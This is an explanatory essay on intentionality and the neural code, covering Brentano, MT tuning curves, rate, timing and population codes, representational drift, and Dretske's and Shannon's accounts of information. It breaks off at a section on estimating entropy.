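# Intentionality in neural systems and the problem of the neural code

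## What it means for a brain state to be about something

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief about Paris, the memory of a song and the sight of a cup on a table all have it. Philosophers mostly apply the word to whole thinking minds, but neuroscientists describe single cells and groups of cells in similar terms, saying that one neuron represents a face and another a corner of a room. These descriptions rely on the idea of a neural code, a scheme by which activity in the brain stands for features of the world. Philosophers and neuroscientists still disagree about whether such a code exists and what would make a cell's activity stand for one thing rather than another.

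A cell in the middle temporal area (MT), a small patch of a macaque monkey's visual cortex, may fire fastest when something moves to the right through a certain region of the monkey's view, and slowest when something moves to the left there. *Structure and Function of Visual Area MT* (Born and Bradley, 2005) calls rightward the preferred direction of such a cell and leftward its null direction. The cell's firing reliably goes along with rightward motion, but if the firing is about that motion, something besides the correlation probably makes it so. A person's heart rate also goes along with excitement, as *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) observes, and hardly anyone thinks that a pulse is about excitement in the way that a thought can be.

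### Brentano's problem

The modern discussion starts with the philosopher Franz Brentano's *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). The word "intentionality" goes back to the Latin *tendere*, and suggests a mind aiming at things as an archer aims at a target. Beliefs, fears and perceptions have intentionality, as well as intentions to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* attributes three theses to Brentano. The first is that mental states are directed at things other than themselves. The second is that those things have "intentional inexistence", which may mean that they exist in the mind, that they need not exist, or both. The third is that all mental states, and only mental states, are directed in this way.

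If Cleopatra kisses Caesar, both of them exist, and the same holds when one thing causes another or is larger than it. Thinking of something also looks like a relation, between a thinker and the thing thought of, yet people love Anna Karenina and admire Sherlock Holmes, who never existed. In an appendix of 1911, Brentano wrote that the thinker has to exist but "the object of his thinking need not exist at all". He came to doubt that thinking of something was a relation, and suggested calling it "quasi-relational".

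Thoughts about things that do not exist are awkward for a physicalist, who holds that minds are wholly physical. A brain state has physical relations only to things that exist, such as neighbouring cells, light, and the objects that reflected the light, so none of these relations connects a neuron to Sherlock Holmes. Morgan and Piccinini (2017), in *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Intentionality*, add a complication. Thoughts cause behaviour, and they seem to do so because of what they are about. Suzy goes to Graceland because she wants to meet Elvis. Elvis is dead and does not act on her, so the cause must lie in her present state, but an explanation that left Elvis out would not tell us why she went.

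In the 1950s Roderick Chisholm recast the puzzle as one about language. "Suzy wants to meet Elvis" can be true whether or not Elvis exists. "Ava believes that Hesperus is shining" can be true while "Ava believes that Phosphorus is shining" is false, although both names refer to the same planet. Sentences about kissing and kicking lack these features, and Chisholm concluded that no description free of mental terms could replace the sentences that have them. W. V. Quine accepted the argument in 1960, but because he thought that only the entities of physical theory exist, he inferred that there are no intentional states. Most philosophers interested in the brain have resisted both conclusions and try to explain aboutness in terms that a biologist could accept.

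### Content and vehicle

Philosophers separate the content of a state from its vehicle. The content is what the state conveys about something, for example that there is an edge here. The vehicle is the physical state that has the content, such as a pattern of electrical pulses in a group of cells. The ink of a printed sentence is part of the vehicle and has a colour, but the sentence's content does not. An internal state that has content is called a representation, though philosophers disagree about what else a state needs to count as one. Content also differs from the object, which is the actual thing the state is about. *Locating representations in the brain*, an introduction to a collection of papers by philosophers and neuroscientists, gives the example of a thought about the Tooth Fairy, which has content but no object.

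One can specify a state's content by giving the condition under which the state and the world agree. The belief that Elvis is dead is true if Elvis is dead, and the desire for a martini is fulfilled if the drinker gets one. A belief or perception therefore misrepresents when its content is false of the actual situation, as when a walker takes a twig for a snake. A state can be about something that does not exist, Brentano's missing object, without misrepresenting. The walker's error seems to involve both, since there is no snake, but Morgan and Piccinini note that the belief that Elvis is dead is correct even though it is about a man who no longer exists.

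In perception, a chain of causes usually leads to the brain state. The ball rolling across the floor is the distal cause of the MT cell's firing, and the shifting pattern of light it casts on the retina is the proximal cause. When people say what they see, they ordinarily name the distal cause, the ball.

Many things have only derived content, which depends on someone interpreting them. The sign ">" means "greater than" because mathematicians introduced it for that purpose. Lässig (2025) points out in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* that the same string of bits is a picture if one program reads it and music if another does, and that nothing in the string makes either reading the correct one. A brain cannot get all its content this way, because the interpreter would need thoughts with content of their own, and the same question would arise about the interpreter's brain. So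 a theory of the brain seems to need original content, which a state has without an interpreter.

Philosophers dispute whether a neuron's content, if it has any, is what Brentano was describing. Piccinini's blog post *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* argues that much intentionality is unconscious, and that internal representations with the right role and content already explain a good part of it. The post responds to Angela Mendelovici and David Bourget, who see little progress. They replied that explaining "representation" as brain scientists use the word is one of the easy problems, and that the hard problem is explaining the aboutness anyone notices in thinking that 2+2=4 or seeing a blue cup. They allow that representation in the scientists' sense and aboutness might turn out to be the same, but they want an argument for it, and they hold that something can be capable of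 error without having aboutness in Brentano's sense. Piccinini's own paper with Morgan gives them some support, because it finds representations of the neuroscientific kind in plants and concludes that somebody still has to say what is special about mental ones.

### Neurons and their tuning

A neuron receives signals from many other cells and sends its own as spikes, electrical pulses of about a millisecond each. One spike looks much like the next, so physiologists usually describe a cell by its firing rate, the number of spikes per second. Edgar Adrian, who used vacuum tubes to amplify nerve signals in the early twentieth century, already held that the rate carries the information. A monkey's MT cells fire at about 8 spikes a second in darkness and about 20 when the animal watches randomly moving dots, according to figures in *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception*. When some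 of the dots begin to move together, the rate rises in the cells tuned to that direction and drops in those tuned to the opposite one.

A visual cell's receptive field is the region of the visual field in which a stimulus changes the cell's firing. Experimenters find it by showing a small patch of moving dots at different places on a screen and noting where the cell responds most. A tuning curve plots the cell's average response against the value of a stimulus feature. In *Direction and Orientation Selectivity of Neurons in Visual Area MT*, Albright (1984) measured tuning curves for 110 MT cells in anaesthetized macaques, using slits, spots and fields of dots that moved in 16 directions, and fitted a bell-shaped function to each curve. The curves were broad, with an average width of 95 degrees at half height, so a typical cell tuned to rightward motion still gives about half its peak response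 when the dots move about 47 degrees above or below the horizontal.

V1, the primary visual cortex, is the main entry point to the cortex for signals from the eyes. In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to a slit of light at one orientation and hardly at others. MT is a later visual area, though it can be as few as five synapses (junctions between neurons) from the light receptors. Its receptive fields, the parts of the visual field its cells respond to, are roughly ten times as wide as V1's. In inferotemporal cortex, towards the lower side of the brain, a simple weighted sum of many cells' firing is enough to distinguish kinds of object. The hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobe, contains place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular place.

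### The code and the content

Physiologists who study the neural code ask which features of activity carry information, such as the firing rate, the timing of single spikes or the pattern across many cells. Statistical methods can answer much of this question. Experimenters show an animal many stimuli, record the spikes, and build a decoder that estimates the stimulus from the activity. If a decoder given spike times performs better than one given only firing rates, the timing carries information that the rates do not.

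Decoding a stimulus from neural activity does not settle what the activity is about. The experimenters chose the stimuli and labelled them, and the decoder returns their labels. Suppose a monkey holds its eyes still while dots drift across a screen. One physiologist labels the trials "object moving right" and another labels them "image moving right on the retina". Their decoders will score the same, because both labels apply to the same trials. The problem also arises in practice with place cells. Physiologists agree that these cells fire at particular places, but still argue over whether the firing depends on nearby or distant landmarks, and whether it represents only space. Conversely, one might be sure that a monkey sees something moving right without knowing whether firing rates or spike times carry that information.

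### Four tests for an account of content

An account of content has to pick out one of the many things that correlate with a brain state. Born and Bradley list five stimulus properties that mainly determine an MT cell's response: position on the retina, direction, speed, size, and binocular disparity, the difference between the two eyes' images that gives a sense of depth. Many combinations of these can produce the same middling firing rate. It can also be unclear what kind of thing has the properties. A V1 cell that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one could, as Baker and colleagues say, represent an edge in the image, the border between two objects, or a bit of texture. Some properties always occur together. Animals with hearts have kidneys, so any state that correlates with one correlates with the other, although thinking of a creature as having a heart is not thinking of it as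 having kidneys. Correlation also fails to rule out looser descriptions. If a cell's firing in a frog makes it likely that a fly is near, it makes it at least as likely that a fly or an eagle is near, but an account should not make "a fly or an eagle" the content.

An account of what a brain state is about must also allow for error. If a state were simply about whatever triggers it, the walker's snake-state would be about both snakes and twigs, and the walker could never mistake a twig for a snake. More careful measures of correlation do not solve this problem. Baker and colleagues imagine a person wearing prism glasses that flip the incoming image, who reaches left for a cup on the right. The flip destroys no information, and this person's brain states depend on the positions of things as strongly as anyone else's. The reach still misses, and the natural explanation is that the visual system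 has misrepresented where the cup is.

A brain state about an object must also represent the object itself, not just its image on the retina. Experiments can partly settle whether cells in the middle temporal area (MT) do this. When a monkey's eyes turn left, the image of a motionless room slides to the right, and a cell tuned to rightward motion may fire. Whether the cell has erred depends on whether its firing is about the image, which moved, or the room, which did not. In *Modulation of Visual Signals in Macaque MT and MST Neurons*, Chukoskie and Movshon (2009) had two monkeys follow a moving target with their eyes while dots moved in a window that travelled with their gaze, which let the experimenters control the motion on the retina. Cells that tracked speed in the world should have shifted their preferred retinal speed to compensate for the eye movement. The 61 MT cells showed no systematic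 shift, while the 62 cells in the neighbouring medial superior temporal area (MST), which receives signals from MT, showed a weak shift in the expected direction.

That favours the retina, but *A Neural Mechanism for Optic Flow Parsing in Macaque Visual Cortex* (Peltier, Anzai and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence against a purely retinal account. Monkeys judged the direction of a patch of dots while the surrounding dots streamed outwards or inwards, as the scene does when an animal moves forwards or backwards. The patch's motion on the retina was the same in each condition, but the activity of the MT cells changed with the surroundings, in a way that accounts for part of the bias in the monkeys' judgements. MT activity therefore seems to track something between motion on the retina and motion in the world. Even perfect tracking of objects would only be a better correlation, and a sceptic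 could still ask what makes the activity about those objects.

The remaining test is whether the content affects what the animal does. A brain state can carry information that bears on an animal's goals, in a form that other cells could easily read, and still go unused. For instance, *Neural Selectivity for Visual Motion in Macaque Area V3A* compares recordings in which 82 per cent of MT cells and 79 per cent of cells in another visual area, V3A, were strongly selective for direction. These figures don't show which of the cells a monkey relies on when it reports what it saw. Physiologists can learn more by interfering with the cells, and electrically stimulating MT does shift the direction that monkeys report.

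Even a successful intervention shows only that the spikes matter. A spike affects the next cell in the same way whether it is about the ball, the retina or nothing, so an account of content needs a reason to think that content explains anything beyond what the spikes explain. One possible reason is that the spikes explain why the monkey's arm moved, while the content explains why the reach succeeded when a ball was there and failed when there was none.

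## Which features of neural activity carry information

Spikes are so alike that information can lie only in when they occur and which cells fire them. Physiologists have looked for it in the firing rate, the timing of spikes, the pattern across many cells, and the identity of single specialised cells. Each idea goes back to an experiment that still supports it, and a nervous system could use different codes in different places.

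### Rate and timing

In 1926 Edgar Adrian and Yngve Zotterman recorded from the nerve of a small frog muscle. They cut away strips of the muscle until only one stretch receptor, a sense organ that responds to pulling, was left, and then hung weights from the remaining muscle. Heavier weights produced more spikes per second but not larger ones. When a weight was left on, the spikes gradually became less frequent. Firing rate therefore gives a measure of the strength of a steady stimulus.

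A rate is an average, though, and averaging takes time or repetition. An experimenter can show the same stimulus twenty times and pool the counts, but an animal usually has to act on a single presentation. Bialek, Rieke and colleagues made this point about the blowfly in *Reading a Neural Code*, a conference paper that preceded their better-known 1991 article in *Science*. A fly chasing another can correct its course within about 30 milliseconds. H1, a neuron that responds to horizontal motion across much of the fly's view and seems to be necessary for this steering, fires at most 100 to 200 spikes a second, so at most three to six spikes can arrive in that time. The fly also has only a few such cells to average over.

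The experimenters showed a fly a random pattern that jumped sideways every half millisecond in steps of random size, and recorded the times of H1's spikes. A tuning curve goes from the stimulus to the average response. They went the other way, and asked what motion had produced a given run of spikes. Their procedure replaces every spike with the same short waveform, F, and adds the waveforms up:

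estimated velocity at time t = F(t − t₁) + F(t − t₂) + F(t − t₃) + …

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the spike times, and the experimenters chose F to minimize the squared difference between the estimated and the true velocity. The sum followed the true motion closely, even for stretches of the recording not used to find F, and extra terms for pairs of spikes hardly improved it. An estimate made 10 milliseconds after the motion was useless, since the light receptors take about that long to respond. Estimates improved as the delay increased to about 40 milliseconds, which is close to the fly's reaction time. Over one second, someone reading H1's spikes could detect a slow wobble of 0.01 degrees, although the fly's light receptors are 1.35 degrees apart.

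This result shows that a few individual spikes can matter. People often cite it as evidence for a timing code, but the reconstruction got only slightly worse when Bialek and colleagues randomly shifted the spikes by several milliseconds. One could also describe H1 as having a firing rate that changes very fast. The experimenters resist that description because a window with one or two spikes gives nothing to average. I think "rate" and "timing" here differ mainly in the length of time over which one counts spikes.

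Finer timing does matter in hearing. A sound from the left reaches the left ear a fraction of a millisecond before the right. *Information theory and neural coding*, by Borst and Theunissen, lists sound localisation and bat echolocation among the cases where physiologists first found that precise spike times count. In *Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains*, Strong, Koberle and colleagues measured up to 90 bits per second in the spike times of H1, a unit that the next section explains.

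### Specialised cells

Horace Barlow had found cells in the frog's retina that respond best to a spot about as large as a fly within the frog's reach. In 1972 he generalised from findings like this one. He proposed that as signals pass inwards from the sense organs, cells become more selective and fewer are active at once. Eventually, a perception corresponds to activity in a small number of cells, each standing for something about as complex as what a word stands for. He also proposed that, unlike in Adrian's frog, a high firing rate in one of these cells would represent confidence that the thing is there, not its strength or size.

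The best-known evidence for such cells comes from people. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from eight patients with epilepsy. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in the patients' medial temporal lobes, the region that includes the hippocampus, to find where their seizures began. The patients looked at pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. Of 993 units (single cells, or small groups that an electrode could not separate), 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of these responded to the same person or thing across very different pictures. One fired for photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman, and her written name alone, which shares no visual features with her face.

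Many cells must respond to Aniston, and each probably responds to other things too. An electrode samples only a few dozen of the hundreds of millions of cells in the region, and a patient sees perhaps a hundred pictures, so researchers would be very unlikely to find an Aniston cell if the brain kept one cell for each acquaintance. The Aniston cell later also fired for Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. It stayed nearly silent for photographs of Aniston with Brad Pitt, so it is hard to say that its firing simply meant "Aniston".

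### Populations

Most cells are much less selective than these, and their firing changes with several features at once. For example, a line at a certain tilt might make one V1 cell fire 40 spikes and another, with a different preferred tilt, fire 10. At half the contrast, the same line makes them fire 20 and 5. Neither count alone determines the tilt, since the first cell could also fire 20 spikes in response to a higher-contrast line at a tilt further from its preferred one. But the ratio of the two counts is 4 at both contrasts, because contrast multiplies both cells' firing by the same factor, c. The counts are c × f₁(tilt) and c × f₂(tilt), where f₁ and f₂ are the cells' tuning curves, so c cancels in the ratio.

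The ratio of two cells' spike counts stays the same across contrasts only if contrast multiplies both counts by the same factor. If each cell also fired 5 spikes regardless of the stimulus, the counts would be 45 and 15 for the bright line and 25 and 10 for the faint one, so the ratio would fall from 3 to 2.5. Spike counts also vary from trial to trial. A cell that averages 5 spikes commonly fires anywhere from 3 to 7, and if the other cell fired 20, the ratio would range from about 2.9 to 6.7. Two different tilts can also produce the same ratio, because a line rotated by 180 degrees looks the same. A third cell with another preferred tilt usually distinguishes them, and averaging over a large group of cells removes much of the trial-to-trial variation, provided the cells do not all vary together.

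In 1986, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues estimated the direction of monkeys' reaches by combining the activity of 224 cells in the arm area of motor cortex, which helps to control movement. The monkeys reached from a central point to targets in eight directions in three-dimensional space. Each cell fired most for one direction and less as the movement turned away from it, roughly following the cosine of the angle between the two. The experimenters drew an arrow for each cell along its preferred direction, with a length equal to the difference between the cell's firing during the reach and its own average. If the cell fired below average, they pointed the arrow backwards. The sum of the arrows, which they called the population vector, pointed close to the direction in which the hand moved.

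A group of cells can together indicate a direction that none of them prefers. Suppose four imaginary cells prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees in a plane, and the hand moves at 30 degrees. Each cell contributes an arrow along its preferred direction, scaled by the cosine of the angle between that direction and the movement. The scaled lengths are 0.87, 0.5, −0.87 and −0.5. The negative arrows point the opposite way and so add to the positive ones. The sum is 1.73 along the 0-degree axis and 1 along the 90-degree axis, which is an arrow at exactly 30 degrees.

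The population vector is a decoder that experimenters built, and its success does not settle whether motor cortex represents direction. The review *Cortical circuit dynamics underlying motor skill learning* points out that the same cells' firing also correlates with the hand's position and acceleration and with the size of the movement, and that these relations change from one behaviour to another. Some researchers therefore regard the tuning to direction as a by-product of a system that generates movements. The population vector could still give the correct direction if they are right, because it needs only cells whose firing varies with direction, whatever the reason.

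### Cells that respond to combinations

Many cells in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, respond to several features and also to combinations of features, in ways that adding up their separate responses would not predict. Physiologists call this mixed selectivity. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues showed how useful it could be in 2013, with recordings of 237 prefrontal cells in two monkeys. A monkey saw one of four objects and then one of the remaining three, and had to remember both in order. In some blocks of trials it judged whether a later sequence matched (recognition), and in others it picked out the two objects in the right order with its eyes (recall). Four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two tasks made 24 conditions. One cell responded to object C when it came first, and more strongly in recognition blocks. Another responded to objects A and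 D when they came second, but only in recall blocks and only after C.

These responses can let a downstream cell make distinctions it otherwise could not, although they look disordered if each cell is expected to stand for one thing. Suppose that one cell fires a single spike for object A and none for object B, and another fires a single spike in a recall task and none in a recognition task. A third cell, downstream, adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold. No choice of weights will make it fire for A in recall and B in recognition but not for A in recognition or B in recall. Each input cell fires one spike across the two wanted cases and one across the two unwanted cases, so both pairs have the same summed input, and the wanted cases cannot both have higher totals than the unwanted ones. Now add an input cell with mixed selectivity, which fires a single spike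 only for A in recall. If its weight is 2 and the other two weights are −1, the total is 0 in both wanted cases and −1 in both unwanted cases, so a threshold between those values separates them.

Twenty-four conditions can be sorted into two groups in 2²⁴ ways, or nearly 17 million. Rigotti and colleagues estimated how many of these groupings a weighted sum of the recorded activity could produce, and found that it could produce all of them once they had enlarged the sample with artificial cells modelled on the real ones. For a simulated population in which each cell responded to only one aspect of the task, the number was below 256. The number for the real cells fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes in the recall task. This is what one would expect if the monkeys relied on the lost groupings, though it does not prove that losing them caused the mistakes.

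Mixed selectivity is awkward for philosophers who want to assign separate contents to separate parts of the brain, as Nicholas Shea does in his account of representation. Burnston, in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, argues that the prefrontal cortex has no such division, because every cell contributes to the pattern for every feature. On Burnston's view the vehicle, meaning whatever carries the content, is the activity of the whole population, which can be pictured as a point moving through a space with one axis for each cell. The vehicle is still real, because different features of a task bend the point's path in distinguishable ways. A population that responds to two objects at once also has to keep their features apart, which is known as the binding problem.

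### Tuning that drifts

Any of these codes would be of little use if the relation between neural activity and the feature it encodes did not last. In several parts of the brain, this relation changes over days or weeks while the animal's behavior stays the same. Physiologists call this representational drift.

Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, followed the same cells for a month in five mice that had already mastered a virtual-reality maze. The colour of the walls at the start, white or black, indicated whether to turn left or right at the end. On any one day, about 29 per cent of the active cells in the posterior parietal cortex fired differently enough on the two kinds of trial for a decoder to tell them apart better than chance from that cell alone. Only about 2 per cent of such cells did so on every day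 the experimenters could find them. The mice kept performing well, and they seem to have needed this area, since silencing it cut their success rate from about 85 per cent to just above chance, even weeks after they had learned the task.

The population changed much less than its individual cells. Each day a similar share of cells carried information about the trial, and a decoder fitted to that day's activity did about equally well. A decoder fitted on one day and not refitted got worse as the days passed, but it stayed above chance for more than a week because cells mostly lost or gained a preference for one kind of trial, and fewer than 5 per cent reversed their preference.

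Drift is greater in the olfactory cortex, which receives signals about smells. Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, tracked 379 units in six mice for 32 days and presented the same odours every eight days. Only 2.8 per cent of the units kept stable responses. A decoder that used activity from the first 200 milliseconds after a sniff identified 74 per cent of the odours on the day it was fitted and 33 per cent after 32 days, where chance was 25 per cent. Mice that had received a shock with one odour continued to retreat from it into an artificial burrow, although responses to that odour drifted as fast as responses to neutral ones.

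This experiment shows less about the animal's use of the code than the parietal one does, because nobody silenced the olfactory cortex and the mice may have recognised the dangerous odour by another route. The olfactory bulb, an earlier stage, sends signals to several other areas, and *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports that its cells' responses to odours are relatively stable over six months. Drift also depends on the stimulus. *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024) notes that mouse visual cortex responds to moving stripes in much the same way for weeks, while its responses to natural films change considerably.

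### What causes it

Most explanations of representational drift start with the synapses, which go on changing after an animal has learned a task. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* reviews several theories of this kind. In one, learning is noisy and many patterns of connection serve equally well, so a circuit wanders among them. In another, continued training slowly moves the circuit towards solutions that use fewer active cells. In a third, storing new memories overwrites part of what stored the old ones. Schoonover and colleagues provide some support for the third theory. They found that responses to odours a mouse smelled every day drifted at less than half the rate of responses to unfamiliar ones, and that the difference disappeared once the daily exposure stopped. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) compares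 how activity shifts in artificial networks trained on one task after another, looking for patterns characteristic of different learning rules. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* instead proposes a mechanism that does not require the connections to change.

Part of the drift may come from the animal's behaviour. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, tracked the eyes of 14 people who looked freely at the same images in six sessions over two to four weeks. The further apart two sessions were, the more the places where people looked differed. The researchers then dimmed the parts of each image that a person had looked at least and showed the altered images to an artificial network with fixed connections, whose activity also drifted. The shift in gaze was small, with the time between sessions explaining about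 0.1 per cent of the variation, and the network is only a model of a visual cortex. Still, eye movements could help explain why films produce more drift than stripes, since a film offers more places to look.

The result also weakens an argument by Schoonover and colleagues, who reasoned that a change in the animals' state, such as alertness, could not have caused the changes in odour responses because these built up over time instead of fluctuating around an average. Yuan and colleagues show that changes in behaviour can also build up over time. But gaze does not explain changes in responses to smells, and a general change in sniffing would not easily explain why responses to familiar and unfamiliar odours drifted at different rates in the same cells on the same days. In the parietal experiment, Driscoll and colleagues compared trials on which the mice had run in similar and dissimilar ways,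 and the difference in activity was small relative to the change over weeks.

### How other areas could cope

Some drift does not affect the cells downstream. If a cell adds the firing of two others, one of them can drop by three spikes while the other rises by three, and the sum will stay the same. With a hundred input cells and one weighted sum, activity can change in 99 independent directions without affecting the result. Driscoll and colleagues think that much of the parietal drift goes in such directions, and that this needs no special coordination, because in a large population most directions are harmless. However, *Representational drift under spontaneous activity* (2025) observes that confining all drift to the harmless directions would take a learning mechanism that exactly cancelled the random changes in the others.

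A failed decoder does not prove that the brain's own readout has failed. The simulations in *Stability through plasticity* include populations that drift while a fixed weighted sum of all their cells' activity stays correct, and an experimenter who records only some of the cells can easily miss that sum. The downstream connections may also change in step with the drift. For example, a simple artificial network might multiply its input x by a matrix A to get the activity of its middle layer, then multiply that by B to get its output, BAx. Replacing A with GA and B with BG⁻¹, for any invertible matrix G, can change the middle layer's activity, but the output stays the same because BG⁻¹GAx = BAx. In *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), a network of this kind drifted among equivalent solutions, and a decoder fitted to its middle layer at the start quickly lost accuracy although the network's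 output never changed.

In a brain, no one adjusts both sets of connections at once, so the downstream area would have to detect the drift from the activity it receives. In *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, Micou and O'Leary (2026) calculated how well this could work at best. Their decoder learns each cell's tuning on the first day, when it has access to the true stimuli, and afterwards gets only the cells' activity. Cells with similar tuning tend to fire together, so when a cell stops firing with one group and starts firing with another, its tuning has probably changed. These correlations determine only the differences between the cells' preferred directions. They would not change if every preferred direction rotated by the same angle, so the decoder also needs its estimates from the day before.

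Small changes in tuning are hard to distinguish from noise in neural activity. In the simulations, the decoder kept up with drift better when a few cells made large jumps than when all the cells shifted slightly, even though the overall rate of drift was the same. Micou and O'Leary reanalysed Driscoll's recordings and a set from mouse visual cortex, where drift is slower. By their fit, sudden jumps accounted for about 74 per cent of the changes in parietal cortex and 58 per cent in visual cortex. The difference is in the direction expected if changes in fast-drifting areas had to be easy to detect. However, the estimates overlap, the animals were doing different things, and no one has yet recorded a drifting population together with the cells that read it.

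### A dictionary that goes out of date

The match between patterns of spikes and features of the world can change over time, so a dictionary, as people often picture the neural code, can go out of date. Most entries for single cells compiled on the first day of the parietal recordings would be wrong within a month. Entries for whole populations would last longer, but some would also become wrong. In the olfactory cortex, even the pattern of similarities among the responses to different odours changed, so a rotation could not correct the old entries.

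A fixed dictionary could still exist at a level that experimenters have not measured, such as a weighted sum of far more cells than they can record. Or the brain could continually revise its dictionary, as Micou and O'Leary's decoder does. *Wider Than the Sky* goes further and treats the olfactory cortex as evidence against the idea of mapping the world onto the brain. This conclusion is close to Romain Brette's case against neural codes, discussed in its own section below.

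A few parietal cells reverse their preference, firing on left-turn trials at first and on right-turn trials some weeks later. If such a cell's firing still meant a left turn, its later spikes would be errors, yet the mouse turns correctly. It seems more natural to say that the firing has come to stand for something else. In that case, whatever gives the firing its content must be able to change within weeks while the maze and the mouse's behaviour in it stay the same.

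## The view that a neuron represents what it carries information about

If a cell represents whatever its firing carries information about, the parietal cells that reverse their preference pose no puzzle. Their firing carries information first about left turns and some weeks later about right turns, so what they represent changes too. Physiologists often write as if they held this view. They look for the stimulus that a cell's firing best indicates and say that the cell represents that stimulus. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the view its classic defence in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981).

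The view is attractive largely because information does not need an interpreter. Tracks in the snow carry information about the animal that left them even if nobody sees them, and light from a distant star carries information about the star's chemistry. Dretske (1983) argued in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* that information existed before minds did, and that minds developed out of it. If that is right, a brain state can have content even if nobody reads it.

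### Dretske's definition

On Dretske's definition, a signal carries the information that something is F if the probability that it is F is 1 given the signal and less than 1 without it. A working fuel gauge that reads above empty carries the information that there is petrol in the tank, because it would not give that reading if the tank were empty. The information a signal carries also depends on what the receiver already knows. The news that a chess knight is not on one square carries the information that it is on another only for someone who has already ruled out the remaining squares.

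Dretske had several reasons for insisting on certainty. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal might carry the information that a ball is red (probability 0.91) and the information that it is large (0.91), but not that it is red and large, since the probability of both could be 0.83. Information would also be lost over a chain of copies, each 0.91 reliable, even though no single copy lost it. If someone draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, nobody knows that it is red, so it would be odd to say that anyone has the information that it is.

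The dependence must also come from a law, not from coincidence. A signal can therefore carry information about only one of two properties that always occur together, such as having a heart and having kidneys. If all the spheres in some region happen to be plastic, a brain state that depends on a thing's being spherical but not on its being plastic carries information only about its shape. But if a law connects two properties, a signal that carries information about one also carries information about the other. Any signal that something is water is also a signal that it contains oxygen. Dretske accepted that information is coarser than belief in this respect.

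If information requires certainty, almost nothing seems to carry any, because the spring in a voltmeter could always break. Dretske replied that measuring how two things vary together requires treating the background as fixed. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on the précis, thought the certainty requirement was a mistake, but not one fatal to Dretske's general plan. Neuroscientists mostly do without the requirement and use a measure that comes in degrees, from the theory of communication that the engineer Claude Shannon published in 1948.

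### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable, H, measures how uncertain its value is:

H(x) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over all the values that x can take, and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a fair die 2.6 bits, and a variable with only one possible value 0 bits. The conditional entropy H(x|y) is the uncertainty about x that remains, on average, once one knows y. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

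I(x;y) = H(x) − H(x|y)

It comes out the same if x and y change places.

*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these quantities with a person who looks at apples and decides which to eat. In a version with invented numbers, 50 of 100 apples are ripe, and a neuron fires for 45 of the ripe ones and 10 of the unripe ones. Before anyone looks at the neuron, the uncertainty about an apple's ripeness is 1 bit. If the neuron fires, the chance that the apple is ripe is 45 in 55, or 82 per cent, and the remaining uncertainty is 0.68 bits. If it stays silent, the chance is 5 in 45, or 11 per cent, and the remaining uncertainty is 0.50 bits. The average remaining uncertainty, weighted by how often each case occurs, is 0.60 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.40 bits.

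By Dretske's definition, the firing of this neuron does not carry the information that an apple is ripe, because 10 unripe apples also set it off, though by Shannon's measure it carries a fair amount of information about ripeness. But Dretske pointed out that Shannon's quantity is an average over all the signals a source can send, and that the amount of information in messages can be averaged but their content cannot. For example, the news of a grandmother's stroke and the news of a daughter's wedding have no average content. Getting content out of mutual information therefore requires a further rule.

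### Sensitivity, specificity and invariance

A figure of 0.40 bits means little until one knows how many bits there were to be had. Pohl and colleagues therefore divide the mutual information between a feature s and a neural response r by one or other entropy:

sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s;r) / H(r)

Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes, and specificity is the share of the variation in the response that the feature explains. In the apple case H(s) is 1 bit and H(r) is 0.99 bits, because the neuron fires for 55 apples in 100, so both measures are about 0.40. They can differ widely. An idealised MT cell that always fires for four of eight equally likely directions of motion, and never for the others, has a specificity of 1 but a sensitivity of a third, because it provides 1 of the 3 bits needed to identify the direction. Doctors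 define the two terms differently, and by their definitions the apple neuron has 90 per cent sensitivity and 80 per cent specificity.

Pohl and colleagues' measure of invariance concerns some other feature n, such as the apple's colour:

invariance = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s)

The quantity I(n;r|s) is the information the response carries about colour among apples of the same ripeness. Invariance is 1 if colour makes no difference to firing once ripeness is fixed.

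Now suppose that the neuron responds to redness, firing for 90 per cent of red apples and 20 per cent of others, regardless of ripeness. If the experimenter uses a variety in which every ripe apple is red and no unripe one is, the counts are unchanged, and the neuron's sensitivity and specificity to ripeness are again about 0.40. Its invariance to colour is 1, because apples of the same ripeness never differ in colour, so colour cannot explain any variation in firing among them. In another variety, half the apples are red and colour is independent of ripeness, so the neuron fires for 55 per cent of both ripe and unripe apples. Its sensitivity to ripeness is now zero, its sensitivity to colour is 0.40, and its invariance to colour falls to 0.60.

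The measures therefore depend on which features the experimenter varies and whether those features vary independently. An experimenter who never thought of colour could not tell from the first set of results that anything was missing. Pohl and colleagues also ask whether the rest of the brain uses the response. They call this the response's functionality, and no purely statistical measure can establish it.

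### How experimenters estimate these quantities

To measure entropy directly, experimenters must estimate the probability of every pattern of activity. No experiment has enough trials to do this for a large group of cells, so they usually fit models instead.

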